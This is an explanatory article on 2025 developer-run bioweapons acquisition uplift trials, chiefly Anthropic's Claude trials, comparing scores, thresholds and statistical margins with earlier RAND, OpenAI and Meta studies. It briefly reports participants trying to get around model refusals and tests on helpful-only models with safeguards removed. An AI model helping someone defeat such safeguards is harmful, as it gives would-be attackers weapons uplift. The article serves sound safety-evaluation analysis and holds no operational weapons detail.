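# Developer-Run Bioweapons Acquisition Uplift Trials of 2025 Frontier Models

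## What is a bioweapons acquisition uplift trial?

A bioweapons acquisition uplift trial is an experiment that measures how much an AI model helps people plan how to obtain a biological weapon. The organisers ask two groups to write acquisition plans, which are end-to-end plans for obtaining such a weapon, without doing any laboratory work. The control group may use the internet, and the other group may use both the internet and the model. Biodefence specialists then grade each plan against a rubric that covers the key steps, and the organisers compare the groups' average scores.

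Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran trials of this kind in 2025 while deciding what safeguards its new models needed. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the document that reports the models' tests and safeguards at release, describes groups of 8 to 10 people who had up to two days to write their plans. Participants could use any software they liked but got no hints about how to use it. Those with Claude could also turn on its research tools and its extended thinking mode, in which the model reasons at greater length. Two outside firms, SepalAI and Mercor, supplied the participants, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

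Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with the tools they would otherwise have. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) divides uplift into the help a model gives in writing a plan from scratch and the help it gives in improving an existing one. Anthropic's trials measured the first kind. Anthropic expresses the result as an uplift multiple, which is the model-assisted group's average score divided by the control group's. If the control group averaged 20% of the available points and the other group 40%, the multiple would be 2×. Because the multiple compares scores on a rubric, 2× does not mean that an attacker would be twice as likely to succeed, and Anthropic says it is unsure how uplift in a test carries over to the real world.

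An acquisition uplift trial is more convincing when participants are randomly assigned to use the model and graders don't know which plans were written with its help. Otherwise, one group may have more capable participants, or graders who expect the model to be dangerous may give higher scores to plans written with it. OpenAI took both precautions in an early trial of GPT-4. Anthropic's description of its own trial in the system card mentions neither.

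### Why the trial has this shape

A model that produces alarming text about pathogens may add nothing to what people can already learn, because much of the same material can be found with a web search. Gupta and colleagues raise this objection to a 2023 classroom exercise in which chatbots gave non-scientists hazardous information. The exercise had no control group, so it could not show what the students would have found by themselves. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports that its team found more dangerous material online than it had expected, including step-by-step methods. (An LLM is a large language model, the technology behind chatbots.) Comparing a model's help with having no information at all would therefore credit the model with everything the internet already supplies.

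The internet is an imperfect baseline, however, because it keeps changing and now contains AI. OpenAI dealt with this by disqualifying any control participant who used a generative model, even one built into a search engine. Anthropic measures success in its weapons tests against what people could achieve with the tools of 2023. A fixed date matters when comparing a series of models, because if each were compared only with its predecessor, many small increases in uplift could add up to a large one without any single test showing it. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) instead describes a small planning trial in which the comparison group had Kimi K3, another company's model. That design answers the narrower question of whether releasing Beam adds to the risk from models that people can already use, but it cannot show how much either model helps compared with no model.

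The second design choice is which version of the model to test. The public version of Claude refuses many questions about weapons, so a trial with it would measure refusals as well as ability. Anthropic therefore uses a helpful-only model, a version with its harmlessness safeguards removed, when it has one. Refusals made a difference in OpenAI's trial, where the experts used a research version of GPT-4 that answered directly and the students used the standard version. By a rough automated count, about 10% of the students' conversations contained a refusal or a technical error, compared with about 1% of the experts', and the students spent a noticeable amount of time trying to get around the safeguards. A helpful-only result describes what someone might get after defeating the safeguards, which is the right thing to know when deciding how strong those safeguards should be. It does not describe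 what an ordinary user would get from the released product.

Developers could put a thousand exam questions to a model overnight, but they involve people for two reasons. First, people draw more out of a model than a fixed list of questions does because, as OpenAI points out, they rephrase, notice mistakes and follow up. They can also miss mistakes or ignore good advice, which a quiz doesn't capture. Second, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the biosecurity specialists the company consulted thought most of the danger came from help with long processes over repeated conversations, and much less from single facts.

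Exam results had also stopped being informative. Specialists average 22.1% on a hard virology test from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Claude Sonnet 3.7, the predecessor of the Claude 4 models, had already scored higher, but Anthropic still judged it well short of the level that would require stronger safeguards.

Trials with people are expensive, and each one exposes new participants to information that organisers would rather not spread. OpenAI gave this exposure as one reason for limiting the number of participants, and it built each task around a different agent so that nobody would learn one complete process. Written plans also don't capture tacit knowledge (the practical know-how people usually learn by doing), access to materials, or the persistence of a real attacker. Anthropic therefore calls text-based trials "substantially weaker proxies" for real-world scenarios.

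### The policy that gives the score its use

An uplift multiple means little without rules for how to respond to it. Anthropic sets those rules in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023, which ties stronger safeguards to defined levels of dangerous capability. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the policy as the first framework of its kind from an AI company and reports that 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones.

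Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was the version in force when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Its two main parts are capability thresholds and AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which the existing safeguards are no longer enough. An ASL is a set of safeguards. Some govern how people may use a model, and others protect its weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to run a copy.

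| Level | Safeguards | Related weapons threshold |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-2 | The baseline for every model: usage rules, training to refuse harmful requests, security that can stop most opportunistic attackers | None |
| ASL-3 | Protection against determined misuse and against theft of the weights by non-state attackers | Significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds |
| ASL-4 | Not yet specified in version 2.2 | Substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes with expert teams |

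The thresholds cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons together. The relevant one for the 2025 trials is CBRN-3, which a model reaches if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to create or obtain such weapons and deploy them. The policy's example of a basic technical background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering.

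An acquisition trial only partly fits this wording. It tests whether a model helps people whom Anthropic calls novices, but it ends with a plan, while the threshold also covers deployment. The policy doesn't quantify "significantly", so Anthropic had to choose what uplift multiple would count as significant.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps this wording almost unchanged under the heading of non-novel chemical and biological weapons, although it no longer organises its recommendations around AI Safety Levels.

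Under version 2.2, Anthropic could keep a model at ASL-2 only if it showed that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold. If the company could not show this, even because the findings were unclear, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

Anthropic divides its tests the same way, into rule-out and rule-in evaluations. A rule-out evaluation is meant to show that a model is below a threshold because it misses a performance target that any dangerous model should reach. Reaching that target does not prove that the model has crossed the threshold. Rule-in evaluations are meant to show that it has. They set a higher bar, and Anthropic notes that they typically involve human uplift trials, which makes them slow and complex.

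In May 2025, Anthropic prioritized ruling capabilities out over ruling them in, and it interpreted the acquisition trial the same way. A low enough uplift multiple would have helped clear a model for ASL-2. Claude Opus 4's multiple was so close to the company's limit that Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed the capability threshold. Anthropic released the model under ASL-3, although it had not found that it had.

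### Planning trials before 2025

RAND, an American policy research organisation, used this method before Anthropic did, in a 2023 planning exercise. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes the exercise. Twelve teams of three played attackers in four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two each had the internet plus one of two unnamed language models. The teams worked for seven weeks, with at most 80 hours per member. Eight specialists, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless) and revised their scores after discussion. RAND combined the biology and operations scores with a geometric mean, the square root of their product, because a plan that is unworkable in either respect is unworkable overall. One plan with 1.25 for biology and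 4.50 for operations received a combined score of 2.37, where an ordinary average would have given about 2.9.

Plans written with a model averaged 3.30, and those written without one averaged 3.52. If the models made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). With only twelve plans, the estimate is imprecise. RAND's published figures imply a standard error of about 0.45 points, so the data are also compatible with a true benefit of as much as 0.8 points. Refusals also interfered, and teams with one of the two models found it so unforthcoming that they went back to ordinary search. A team's membership seems to have mattered more than its access to a model. The highest score went to an extra team, outside the main twelve, whose members were skilled at getting around safeguards but owed their result mostly to careful reading of published research.

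OpenAI published its GPT-4 trial in January 2024. The company recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 people with at least one university course in biology. It randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 alongside the internet. Participants worked alone in sessions of up to five hours on five separate tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale for the experts and by 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons, though it acknowledges in a footnote that a test of total accuracy alone would have been significant. The company also questioned whether significance was the right standard, since the usual methods guard against false alarms, and in a safety test a missed danger may do far more harm. It concluded that GPT-4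 gave "at most a mild uplift".

Meta published its trial in July 2024 in the technical paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. Teams of two had six hours to plan a fictitious biological or chemical attack. Some teams had no formal training and others had a moderate amount. The control teams had the internet, and the rest also had Llama 3 with web search, a tool for running code and a preloaded library of hundreds of scientific papers. GPT-4 users had been given a less generous set-up. Experts scored each stage of the plans. Meta found no significant uplift overall, or for either model size or weapon type separately. It reported a power analysis, which calculates how many participants a study needs to detect an effect, but not the number of teams or the size of any difference, so outsiders cannot tell how large an effect the trial could have missed.

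By the end of 2024, every study comparing models against internet access had found a non-significant increase in risk, according to the review *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024). That was a fair summary, though not quite accurate for RAND's trial, where the average went down. These results provide little evidence about current systems, because newer models have long since superseded GPT-4, Llama 3 and whichever models RAND tested in the summer of 2023.

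Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) compares the company's own trials, in which participants with Claude scored far higher than the control group, with RAND's null result, and attributes the change to better models. Differences in trial design could also explain some of the change, since RAND's teams had to struggle with refusals and Anthropic's participants did not. Refusals probably don't explain all of it, because OpenAI's experts met hardly any in 2024 and still gained less than a point out of ten. OpenAI's experts also had only a few hours, compared with up to two days for Anthropic's participants, and used a version of GPT-4 that could not browse the web.

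## What did Anthropic's trials of February and May 2025 find?

In both rounds of trials, people who had Claude wrote much better plans than people who had only the internet, but every plan contained at least one error that graders thought would make it fail. In February 2025, groups using Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 2.1 times as high as the control groups. In May, the multiple was 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Claude Opus 4.

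| Model and participants | Control average | Average with Claude | Difference | Uplift multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, SepalAI participants (February) | 24% ± 9% | 50% ± 21% | 26 points | About 2.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic employees (February) | 27% ± 9% | 57% ± 20% | 30 points | About 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, outside participants (May) | 25% ± 13% | 42% ± 11% | 17 points | 1.70 |
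| Claude Opus 4, outside participants (May) | 25% ± 13% | 63% ± 13% | 38 points | 2.53 |

The two May rows share one control average. Deloitte graded both rounds but revised its rubric in between, so the February and May scores are on different scales.

Anthropic had run a similar trial with Claude 3 in 2024. According to Gupta and colleagues, 30 experts worked in three groups, and Anthropic found no significant uplift. That trial is a poor baseline for the 2025 results because its participants were experts and it covered a mixture of CBRN weapons.

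### The Claude 3.7 Sonnet trials

Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* describes one trial with the company's own employees and another with outside participants from SepalAI. Participants in both trials had 12 hours over two days to write a comprehensive acquisition plan. As in the later Claude 4 trial, the control groups had only basic internet resources, and nobody coached participants in using their tools.

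Anthropic took a score below 50% as a sign that a plan had several key steps wrong. The control groups, who worked from the internet, averaged about 25%. Participants using Claude averaged 50% in one trial and more than that in the other, so their plans were typically far better than the control groups' but still not very good.

Anthropic calls the figure of 2.1 "within-group" uplift because it compares employees with other employees, and SepalAI's participants with one another. Employees who had Claude scored seven points higher than SepalAI's participants who had it, so dividing those employees' average by SepalAI's control average would have given nearly 2.4. Part of that figure would have reflected differences between the two groups. The employees presumably had more practice at getting useful work out of Claude. They don't seem to have known much more about the subject, since without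 a model they scored only three points higher than SepalAI's participants.

Two different groups of people produced almost the same multiple, which is mildly reassuring. If only the employees had improved, the obvious explanation would have been that Claude is especially helpful to the people who build it. But the second trial was not an independent replication. The same firm graded both sets of plans, and the participants did not all use the same model.

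The system card describes the model in these trials as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with safeguards removed. However, Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025), a blog post from the following month, says that SepalAI's participants used two preview versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic identifies only one of them as helpful-only. The employees used either another preview or the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet then available to customers. Some participants may therefore have run into refusals, which would have lowered their scores.

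Anthropic attributes each average to "a variant" of Claude 3.7 Sonnet without naming it, so it is also unclear whose scores were included. The 50% for SepalAI's participants could combine both previews or come from just one. If it combines the helpful-only version, which answered freely, with one that sometimes refused, the helpful-only version may have helped people more than the average suggests.

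None of the groups used the model that Anthropic eventually released. Anthropic ran the trials on snapshots, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training, and chose not to repeat them on the final model. It ran its automated tests on the final model instead and checked that the scores fell within the range of the earlier snapshot used in the trials. This is a reasonable way to check whether the model's knowledge of biology had changed, but it is weaker evidence of how much the model would help a person, because Anthropic runs trials with people partly to learn what automated tests miss.

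Anthropic reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed about as well in the trials as the latest Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which customers were already using. The company gives no separate average for the people who had the older model, so outsiders can't check how close the two were. If the comparison holds, Claude could already roughly double a novice's score at least one model generation before Anthropic reported it in February.

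One employee scored 91%. Anthropic had set 80% in advance as a sign of dangerous capability, but that threshold applied to the group's average. Even the highest-scoring plan from someone with Claude contained mistakes that would have made it fail in reality, so a score above 90% evidently does not mean that a plan would work.

Based on all its biological tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, not just the trials, Anthropic reported that the model gave better advice on key steps, made fewer mistakes on critical ones, and could keep up longer conversations about a whole task. In the March post, Anthropic was more cautious about what this meant for people, writing that the assisted groups "seemed to outperform" the others in "small experiments". It concluded that its models could not reliably guide a novice attacker through the key practical steps of acquiring a weapon. The trial results are consistent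 with that conclusion but can't establish it, because no participant attempted a practical step.

### The Claude 4 trial

For the May release, Anthropic recruited only outside participants. Each group had 8 to 10 people, so a control group and one group for each of the two models would total 24 to 30.

People with Claude Opus 4 scored 38 points higher than the control group, and people with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 17 points higher. Dividing each group's published average by the control group's gives 2.52 and 1.68, slightly below the official multiples of 2.53 and 1.70, so Anthropic must have calculated the official multiples from unrounded scores.

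The system card for the two models gives only a general idea of what earned points. In its weapons trials, Anthropic grades how close a participant's answer came to a working solution, "biomolecularly speaking". This suggests the score mostly reflects whether the biology was right. RAND also scored operations, and an attack plan can fail on logistics even when its science is sound. Anthropic examined whether attempts failed because of weak long-term reasoning, gaps in biological knowledge, or trouble using tools or other parts of the working environment. It has not reported which of these problems made plans fail in the uplift trial.

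The Claude Sonnet 4 group used an earlier snapshot of the model, which Anthropic thinks was probably less capable than the released version. The true multiple for Claude Sonnet 4 is therefore likely to be somewhat higher than 1.70, and the gap between the two models somewhat smaller than 21 points, but the size of the correction can't be calculated. Anthropic called these results "initial" and planned more analysis and testing, though it did not expect to change its conclusion that Claude Sonnet 4 could keep the ordinary ASL-2 safeguards.

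Other tests in the same system card support the trial's ranking of Claude Opus 4 above Claude Sonnet 4. Biosecurity specialists at Deloitte spent three days questioning the two models and judged Claude Sonnet 4 similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and clearly weaker than Claude Opus 4. Anthropic also gave the models two long virology tasks to complete without a human partner. Claude Opus 4 scored 0.83 and 0.72, against 0.55 and 0.64 for Claude Sonnet 4. The gap was much narrower on the second task, so the size of Claude Opus 4's lead depends on the test. An unlucky choice of snapshot can't easily explain all of these results.

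In *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, an article for TIME, Perrigo reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said at the release that performance with Claude Opus 4 was "significantly greater" than with Google search or earlier models. "Significantly" has to be read in its everyday sense, because Anthropic published no significance test for the trial, and Gupta and colleagues accordingly classify its statistics as descriptive. The claim about Google search rests on the 38-point difference from the control group. The claim about earlier models is harder to check from the published scores, because the February groups had different participants, tools and scoring rubrics.

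### What changed between the two rounds

| | February 2025 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Previews of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for some employees | Claude Opus 4 and an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Participants | Anthropic employees and people from SepalAI | People from SepalAI and Mercor |
| Group size | Not published | 8 to 10 |
| Time allowed | 12 hours across two days | Up to two days |
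| Control group's resources | Basic internet | Basic internet |
| Extra features for Claude users | Extended thinking | Extended thinking and Research tools |
| Coaching in the use of tools | None | None |
| Grading | Deloitte, original rubric | Deloitte, updated rubric |
| Anthropic's summary of the task | A plan to "acquire" a biological weapon | A plan to "synthesize" a biological weapon |

The scores in the two system cards are not directly comparable because the rubric changed between February and May. Under the updated rubric, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's multiple fell to 1.53, below Claude Sonnet 4's 1.70. Claude Sonnet 4 looks worse on average scores, since its users averaged 42% in May, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet's users had averaged 50% and 57% in February. The control groups' averages hardly changed between the rounds, which could easily mislead a reader into thinking that the scale had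 stayed the same.

Claude users in the May trial had Research tools for finding and gathering material, while Anthropic mentions no such features in its account of the February trials. Part of the May uplift may therefore have come from better searching rather than from Claude's knowledge, which makes the May multiples less useful as a record of how the models themselves improved. A company deciding how to protect a product is still right to test the model with these tools, because real users would have them too. The tools can't account for the difference between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, since both groups were allowed to use them.

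The time limit may not have changed, since "up to two days" could mean the same 12 hours or considerably more. Extra time would also have helped the control group, and might have reduced the multiple if people with Claude finished early while people without it kept searching.

Dropping the employees made the participants more like the people Anthropic worries about. An AI company's staff are unusually good at using AI, and they may have views on what a safety test of their own product should show. But Anthropic does not describe the outside participants' education or experience. It calls them novices, and its policy concerns people with something like an undergraduate science degree. Biology graduates and programmers could both fit that description, but one group might benefit from Claude much more than the other.

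Anthropic's one-line summary of the task also changed, from a plan to acquire a biological weapon to a plan to synthesise one. Synthesis sounds narrower, since a person could in principle acquire a weapon without making it. But the company kept the trial's name and still asked for a "comprehensive bioweapons acquisition plan" in the longer description, so it may only have reworded the summary. If the assignment also changed, that would be another reason not to compare scores across the two rounds.

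In February, the ± figures were more than twice as large for people with Claude (21 and 20 points) as for people without it (9 in both control groups). In May they were about the same for everyone. Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have helped some people a lot and others hardly at all, while the later models helped people more evenly. The 91% plan would fit that reading. But the explanation may also be more mundane. The February participants used several versions of the model, and some versions might have refused more than others, which would spread out the scores. Depending on what the ± figures stand for, they could also be larger because fewer people had Claude than went without it.

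### What the critical failures add

Deloitte's graders awarded points to each plan and also looked for critical failures, which are errors they judged would make a plan fail in reality. In both rounds they found at least one in every plan, including those written by people using Claude Opus 4 in May.

A separate count of critical failures is necessary because an average can hide a fatal mistake. Suppose a plan has ten equally weighted steps, all of which have to work. A plan with nine correct steps and one disastrous error scores 90% and fails, while one that is slightly vague about all ten steps might also score 90% and be something a determined person could carry out. RAND's geometric mean had dealt with part of this problem. Anthropic did not change its average and reported the critical failures next to it.

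In its September 2025 post on biological risk, Anthropic reports that people with the Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, wrote plans with "substantially fewer critical failures" than the control group. The May system card included a chart of the failures, but its text mentioned only that every participant had at least one. On that measure alone, Claude would appear to have made no difference. The two documents are consistent, but someone who read only the text in May would have come away with a more comforting impression.

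The absence of a single error-free plan offers some reassurance. Participants had up to two days with a capable model that did not refuse to help, and none of them produced a plan that would have worked as written. But the trial ended when they handed in their plans. A real attacker who failed at some step could return to the model, describe what had gone wrong and try again. The trial did not test whether Claude could help someone find and fix a fatal error. If it can, a plan with one such error is much closer to working than a plan with six, and the fall in the number of fatal errors matters more than the fact that no plan was free of them.

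The opposite objection is that graders can find only errors that show up on paper, so a novice in the laboratory might still be unable to carry out a plan with no critical failures. Anthropic accordingly claims only that the trials show it is plausible that AI could help a non-expert attacker more than the internet does, which is a fair description of what a planning exercise can show.

"Substantially fewer" is also hard to weigh because Anthropic shows the failures in charts but does not discuss the numbers in its text. Nor does it explain its counting rules, including whether a missing step counted as a critical failure or only an incorrectly described one did. If only incorrect steps counted, a short, vague plan would have had fewer chances for error than a long, specific one. People with Claude probably wrote longer plans, which would make their lower count more impressive under that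 rule. If missing steps counted as well, many of the control group's failures may have been omissions, and the count would largely repeat what the scores already showed.

### Corrections and missing details

Anthropic has revised the Claude 4 system card since May 2025, but the wording and scores in its account of this trial are the same in the original and later versions. In July the company added a footnote to a passage about conversations between two copies of Claude and tidied some formatting. In September it corrected figures from an unrelated coding test, including one for Claude Opus 4 that rose from 5% to 19%. Since Anthropic corrects numbers in the document when it finds mistakes, the unchanged trial scores are modest evidence that it had found none in them.

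The card, as revised in September, still describes the Claude Sonnet 4 results as initial and the extra testing as planned. Three days after the revision, Anthropic discussed the trial again in its post on biological risk but reported no new averages in the text. If Anthropic did repeat the trial with the released version of Claude Sonnet 4, it had not added the result to either document.

Anthropic has not published the grading rubric for either round or identified the biological agent or agents involved. The only individual result it has released is the score of 91%, and it has not said how many people took part in the February trials. Neither system card explains how the company decided who would use Claude, whether the graders knew which plans came from which group, or what the ± figures represent.

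Anthropic has a good reason for withholding some of this, because a rubric for grading weapons plans comes close to listing what such a plan needs. In its report on the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic explains that it keeps the details of its threat models private to avoid making attempted misuse more likely. It does share its complete assessments with the outside organisations that test its models before release, so a few people beyond Anthropic and Deloitte have been able to examine them more closely.

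That reason doesn't cover everything on the list. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, accept that publishing the rubric might be dangerous, but point out that Anthropic left out even the range of possible scores, information that would help readers and seems unlikely to help an attacker. They couldn't tell whether 100% was the maximum, or how far the trial covered gaining access to laboratories and equipment, which some sceptics regard as the hardest part of making a biological weapon.

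The same argument applies with more force to how people ended up in their groups. Disclosing whether Anthropic drew names at random or let participants choose would not help anyone build a weapon, but it matters a great deal for interpreting the scores. With only eight people in a group, replacing one person who would score 50% with one who would score 91% raises the average by about five points. Two or three unusually able people in the Claude Opus 4 group could therefore account for a noticeable part of its 38-point lead, though hardly all of it. Statisticians can allow for such an imbalance if it arose by chance, but not if it came from the way Anthropic or its contractors filled the groups.

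Outside summaries can't fill these gaps, because they draw on the same few paragraphs. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of the non-profit's comparison of AI companies, lists the Claude 4 trial's group sizes, time limit, recruiters and grader. All of these details come from the system card, and the entry refers readers to the card for the rest.

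## How firm are the uplift multiples and the thresholds they were held to?

Neither the multiples nor the thresholds are very firm. Anthropic compared Claude Opus 4's multiple of 2.53 with a limit of 2.8, but a trial with 8 to 10 people per group is too small to reliably distinguish those two figures. The limit comes from an analysis that Anthropic has not published. A second threshold, at 5, was probably higher than any group in the trial could have reached. The ranking of the two Claude 4 models is more reliable than either model's multiple.

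### Where the thresholds came from

Anthropic described three thresholds in February 2025. It had registered the first in advance. An average score of 80% among people with Claude would indicate that the model had reached the level requiring ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic had then derived two multiples from "further threat analysis". Uplift of 5× or more would mean significant additional risk, and uplift of 2.8× or less would keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic did not say what uplift between the two would mean. It used the same two multiples in May.

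Anthropic worked out the multiples for a "real-world" trial that would also test hands-on skill, access to materials and equipment, and persistence. The 2025 trials tested only written plans, but Anthropic applied a similar threshold to them and called this conservative, presumably because a chatbot helps more with writing than with laboratory work. If so, written trials overstate uplift in practice, and a model that stays under 2.8 in them should also stay under it in a laboratory.

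That argument assumes that a plan's chance of success rises no faster than its score, but it might rise much faster. Suppose a plan has three independent steps, all of which have to work, and treat a group's average score as its chance of getting each step right. At 25% per step, the whole plan works about 1.6% of the time. At 63%, it works about 25% of the time. A multiple of 2.5 on the rubric becomes a multiple of about 16 in the chance of success. Real plans may behave differently, and a practical obstacle that Claude can't help with would bring the real multiple closer to 1. But the text-based threshold is not automatically conservative, and Anthropic has not published the reasoning that would show whether it is.

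Anthropic does disclose that it estimates success rates for whole workflows, with and without a model, and that its best estimates of real-world uplift rely on "a probabilistic model". The thresholds may have come from that model, although Anthropic doesn't say so. Jared Kaplan also mentioned the company's modelling when he told Perrigo that someone using Claude Opus 4 might be able to make a pandemic virus, but he gave no details. Outsiders therefore don't know how many would-be attackers Anthropic assumes, how often they would succeed without AI, how much harm a success would do, or how much risk the company considers acceptable. A figure as specific as 2.8 looks like the result of a calculation, but without the inputs, outsiders can't tell whether a modest change to one of them would have moved the limit to 2 or to 4.

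Anthropic registered the 80% mark before the February trials but does not say whether it chose the two multiples before or after seeing the scores. This is less of a worry for the Claude 4 trial, because Anthropic published both multiples three months before reporting the results.

Developers can explain where at least some thresholds come from without revealing their threat models. Gupta and colleagues, who ran a much larger planning study at Amazon, asked graders to estimate how likely each biological plan was to end in the release of an agent. They compared the estimates with a threshold of 26%, because 23 of the 89 past biological plots in a database of plots with an apparent intent to release an agent had led to use. One can object that the record of past plotters is a strange standard for judging written plans, but Anthropic gives no comparable explanation of its multiples for readers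 to dispute.

AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues more generally that developers usually don't explain why they think their results indicate safety. Anthropic at least published numbers that others could check. Ho and Berg found no clear thresholds for individual biological tests from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta.

### What the 80% mark measures

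In May, Anthropic gave the upper threshold as total uplift of at least 5× "or raw uplift ≥ 0.8", but did not define "raw uplift", which could mean at least three things. In February, the 80% figure had referred to an average score.

| Possible meaning of "raw uplift" | What 0.8 would require if the control group averaged 25% | Claude Opus 4's result |
|---|---|---|
| The assisted group's average score | An average of 80%, or a multiple of 3.2 | 0.63 |
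| The difference between the two averages | An average of 105% | 0.38 |
| The difference divided by the assisted group's average | A multiple of exactly 5 | 0.60 |

Ho and Berg suggest the last of these, although they think a simple difference would be the more natural definition. Their formula explains why 5 and 0.8 appear together, since a multiple of 5 gives (5 − 1) ÷ 5 = 0.8. But it also makes the two conditions identical.

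Alternatively, Anthropic may have carried over its 80% average score under a new name. It uses similar thresholds in other tests. On its long virology tasks, a model that scores below 50% is safely under the ASL-3 threshold, and one above 80% counts as having reached it. In February, the threshold for a set of questions about biological weapons was to match or beat experts on more than 80% of them. So Anthropic may have chosen 80% by convention rather than through a threat analysis.

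The choice of definition affects how strict the upper threshold was. A very good model could have reached an average of 80%, but probably not a multiple of 5. The verdict on Claude Opus 4 doesn't change, because it fell short of 0.8 on all three definitions.

### Why no group could reach 5×

Ho and Berg pointed out the problem with the higher multiple soon after the release. The control group averaged 25%, so a group with five times that score would have to average 125%. If the rubric stops at 100%, a multiple of 5 is possible only when the control group averages 20% or less, and the highest possible multiple in this trial was 4. The ceilings in the February trials were also below 5, at about 4.2 for SepalAI's participants and 3.7 for Anthropic's employees.

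Ho and Berg allow that the scale might go above 100%, which would be unusual for percentages but can't be ruled out.

The ceiling on the uplift multiple seems to have appeared when Anthropic moved its threshold from real-world trials to written plans. If unaided novices succeeded in making a weapon once in a thousand attempts, a fivefold increase would raise that to once in two hundred, leaving plenty of room for larger increases. Written plans are graded on a rubric that gives partial credit, and people with only the internet already score a quarter of the points, so the increase can't exceed fourfold.

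An unreachable threshold can't identify a dangerous model, however capable the model is. This mattered little in May, because Anthropic was mainly trying to rule the danger out, and for that it relied on the 2.8 threshold, which a group could reach. But the 2.8 threshold can also become unreachable. Once a control group averages more than about 36%, no assisted group can exceed 2.8 times its score, so every model passes. Control groups could score that high if they had more time or better search engines, or if graders used a more generous rubric. A limit expressed as a multiple therefore needs to be checked against the control score in each new trial.

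### How close Claude Opus 4 came to the limit

With a control average of 25%, a multiple of 2.8 corresponds to an assisted average of 70%. People with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, seven points below that.

The result depends heavily on how well a handful of people did without the model. Had the control group averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, Claude Opus 4 would have been exactly at the 2.8 threshold, since 63 ÷ 22.5 = 2.8. In a group of nine, one person scoring 22.5 points lower would lower the average that much. Because the control average is a small denominator, taking one point off it raises the multiple by about 0.10, while adding one point to the Claude Opus 4 average raises it by only 0.04.

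The uplift multiple of 2.53 was within the threshold, but Anthropic considered it too close to the limit to clear the model. It did not say how large a margin it required. Chance variation would be one good reason to leave a margin, and the published scores can be used to estimate roughly how large it should be.

### A rough margin of error

Anthropic reports each average with a ± figure but does not say what the figure means, and it gives no intervals for the multiples. The intervals below are independent estimates based on the published averages, and they assume nine people in each group, the middle of the published range.

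The ± figures may be standard deviations, which describe how widely individual scores were spread. In that case, the calculation for Claude Opus 4 (63% ± 13%) and the control group (25% ± 13%) is as follows.

1. Divide each standard deviation by the square root of the group size to get the standard error, the typical chance error in an average: 13 ÷ √9 = 4.33 points.
2. Express that error as a fraction of each average: 4.33 ÷ 25 = 0.173 for the control group and 4.33 ÷ 63 = 0.069 for the Claude Opus 4 group.
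3. Combine the two: √(0.173² + 0.069²) = 0.186. This is approximately the standard error of the multiple's logarithm, which is easier to work with than the multiple itself.
4. Multiply by 1.96, the usual factor for a 95% interval, to get about 0.365, and convert back from logarithms: e^0.365 = 1.44.
5. Divide and multiply 2.53 by 1.44. The interval runs from roughly 1.75 to 3.6.

If the ± figures are already 95% intervals for the averages, the fractions are 13 ÷ 25 = 0.52 and 13 ÷ 63 = 0.206, which combine to 0.56. That converts back to a factor of 1.75, so the interval for the multiple runs from roughly 1.4 to 4.4.

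The same steps work for Claude Sonnet 4 and for a direct comparison of the two models.

| | Published result | 95% interval if ± is a standard deviation | 95% interval if ± is already a 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 against control | 2.53 | 1.75 to 3.6 | 1.4 to 4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 against control | 1.70 | 1.2 to 2.5 | 0.95 to 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 against Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.5 (63% ÷ 42%) | 1.2 to 1.9 | 1.1 to 2.1 |

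Both intervals for Claude Opus 4 include 2.8, so the trial can't show whether the true multiple was under or over the limit. Both intervals exclude 1, which would mean no uplift, and 5.

For Claude Sonnet 4, the meaning of the ± figures matters more. If they are standard deviations, the trial puts the model's uplift comfortably below 2.8. If they are 95% intervals, the trial narrowly fails to rule out either an uplift of 2.8 or no uplift at all. Anthropic had other evidence for keeping Claude Sonnet 4 at ASL-2, including the Deloitte specialists' judgement, so the decision didn't depend on this one number. But without a definition of the ± figures, which Anthropic could have given in one sentence, readers can't tell whether the trial ruled out an uplift of 2.8.

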